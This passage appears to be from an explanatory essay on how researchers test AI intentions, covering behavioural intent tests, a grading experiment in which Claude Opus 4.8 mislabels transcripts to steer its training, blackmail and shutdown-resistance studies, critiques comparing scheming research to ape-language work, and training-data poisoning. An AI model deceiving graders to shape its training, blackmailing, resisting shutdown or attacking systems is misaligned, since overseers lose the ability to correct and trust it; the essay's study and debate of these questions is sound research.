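Researchers can't directly read a model's values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. They change the situation and see whether the model acts differently. In one trial, a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 said he should chew the aspirin unless he was allergic to it. This is evidence that it gave the first answer to make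 him get help.

The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence named the explosive, which may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm. Taken literally, however, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach him. A good test of intent would therefore change the outcome and as little else as possible. The model would also have to believe the change, and researchers would need enough runs to rule out chance.

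### Changing one sentence

Lynch and colleagues ran an experiment that came fairly close to such a test. They asked models to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for instance because the work would help with mass surveillance. The graders only had to say whether the other model had followed the instruction, so the right answer was always "non-compliant".

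In one version, the prompt said the company would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 67 of 90 attempts. In another version, the prompt said the company would train against transcripts labelled "compliant" instead. The transcripts and the right answers were the same, but Opus 4.8 made only 3 mistakes in 90 attempts.

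This is good evidence that the model chose the label for its effect on training. The change might also have affected how suspicious the prompt seemed, since one model wrote that the task was "designed to manipulate my training". Most models from other companies made far fewer mistakes, but the researchers had picked transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend, and other models might mislabel transcripts to defend other causes.

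When the researchers gave the graders a third option, declining to label the transcript, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label about 17 per cent of the time. So it sometimes chose to deceive even when it could have refused honestly. It apparently did this to protect refusals it considered right, which is very different from malice.

### What went wrong with talking apes

Some researchers think tests like these make people see intentions that aren't there. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and colleagues work at AISI, the British institute whose test agents invented fake people.

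A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, apparently inventing a name for it. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimp, Nim. But when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has repeated several mistakes made by the researchers who tried to teach apes language. It relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks proper comparisons, and doesn't clearly define what would count as scheming. They also object to describing models in terms of beliefs and desires when a simpler explanation would do. In one chess study, for example, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model might just have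 been playing badly.

Critics of the blackmail study object that its scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. They argue that the study shows models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. They also suggest that a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver between them. A model told both to finish its work and to shut down faces a similar conflict, but only this second case gets news coverage.

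The headlines are partly fair, because more depends on whether a machine shuts down than on which dessert it recommends. But researchers need to run the harmless version of the test too, because if a model wavers just as often over desserts, its resistance to shutdown may have nothing to do with survival.

Summerfield and colleagues answer several objections they expect from other researchers. One is that a single anecdote is enough to show that something dangerous is possible. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may have cheated or made a mistake, and that we need to see whether it happens again. Another is that AI, unlike apes, is improving fast. They concede this and accept that if researchers wait for every comparison, some results could come too late to be useful.

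A third objection is that a model might scheme because its instructions lead it to. The researchers reply that this would be less worrying, since people can tell an obedient model what to do. That is some comfort if the people giving the instructions are careful and well-meaning, but less so in the case of the founder who wanted help with his fraud.

Later research has addressed some of the criticisms. Lynch and colleagues, including Robert Kirk of AISI, repeated their scenarios, published the transcripts and, in the grading experiment, changed one sentence at a time. But they still wrote the scenarios themselves and searched for ones that produced failures. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that agents can make harmful choices that no researcher wrote into a scenario, though the agents' impossible tasks put them under similar pressure.

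### Playing a villain with real tools

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and his performance doesn't tell us how he behaves offstage. A model that threatens an engineer may also be playing a part.

Some evidence supports this. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, probably because of science fiction in its training. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave it another name, although it also misbehaved fairly often under its own. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per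 cent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

A model that can send emails can send a real threat while playing a part. An actor's gun fires blanks, but if it were loaded and he fired it because the script told him to, he would hurt the other actor just as badly as if he had meant it. The Claude models that broke into real companies during Anthropic's tests had been told they were in a simulation, and this made them more willing to attack.

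Role-played malice may still be less dangerous in some ways than a settled wish to hurt people. A person with a grudge can look for a victim's weak points for years, whereas a model's role may end with the conversation. The cartoonish villain that Wang and colleagues found would be easy to notice, and they removed it with only a little retraining. A model with a settled wish to do harm might hide it and resist retraining.

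A model can also take on a role when nobody expects it to. If a model that has 100 million conversations a day slipped into the role of a villain in only 1 in 100,000 of them, it would do so 1,000 times a day. Most of these conversations might end in a rude answer. But a model partway through a long task with access to someone's files could look for weak points as carefully as a real enemy would, for as long as it stayed in the role.

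People could also bring out such a role on purpose. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could slip bad examples into a company's training data to make its model misaligned. That person's intent would be real even if the model were only playing a part.
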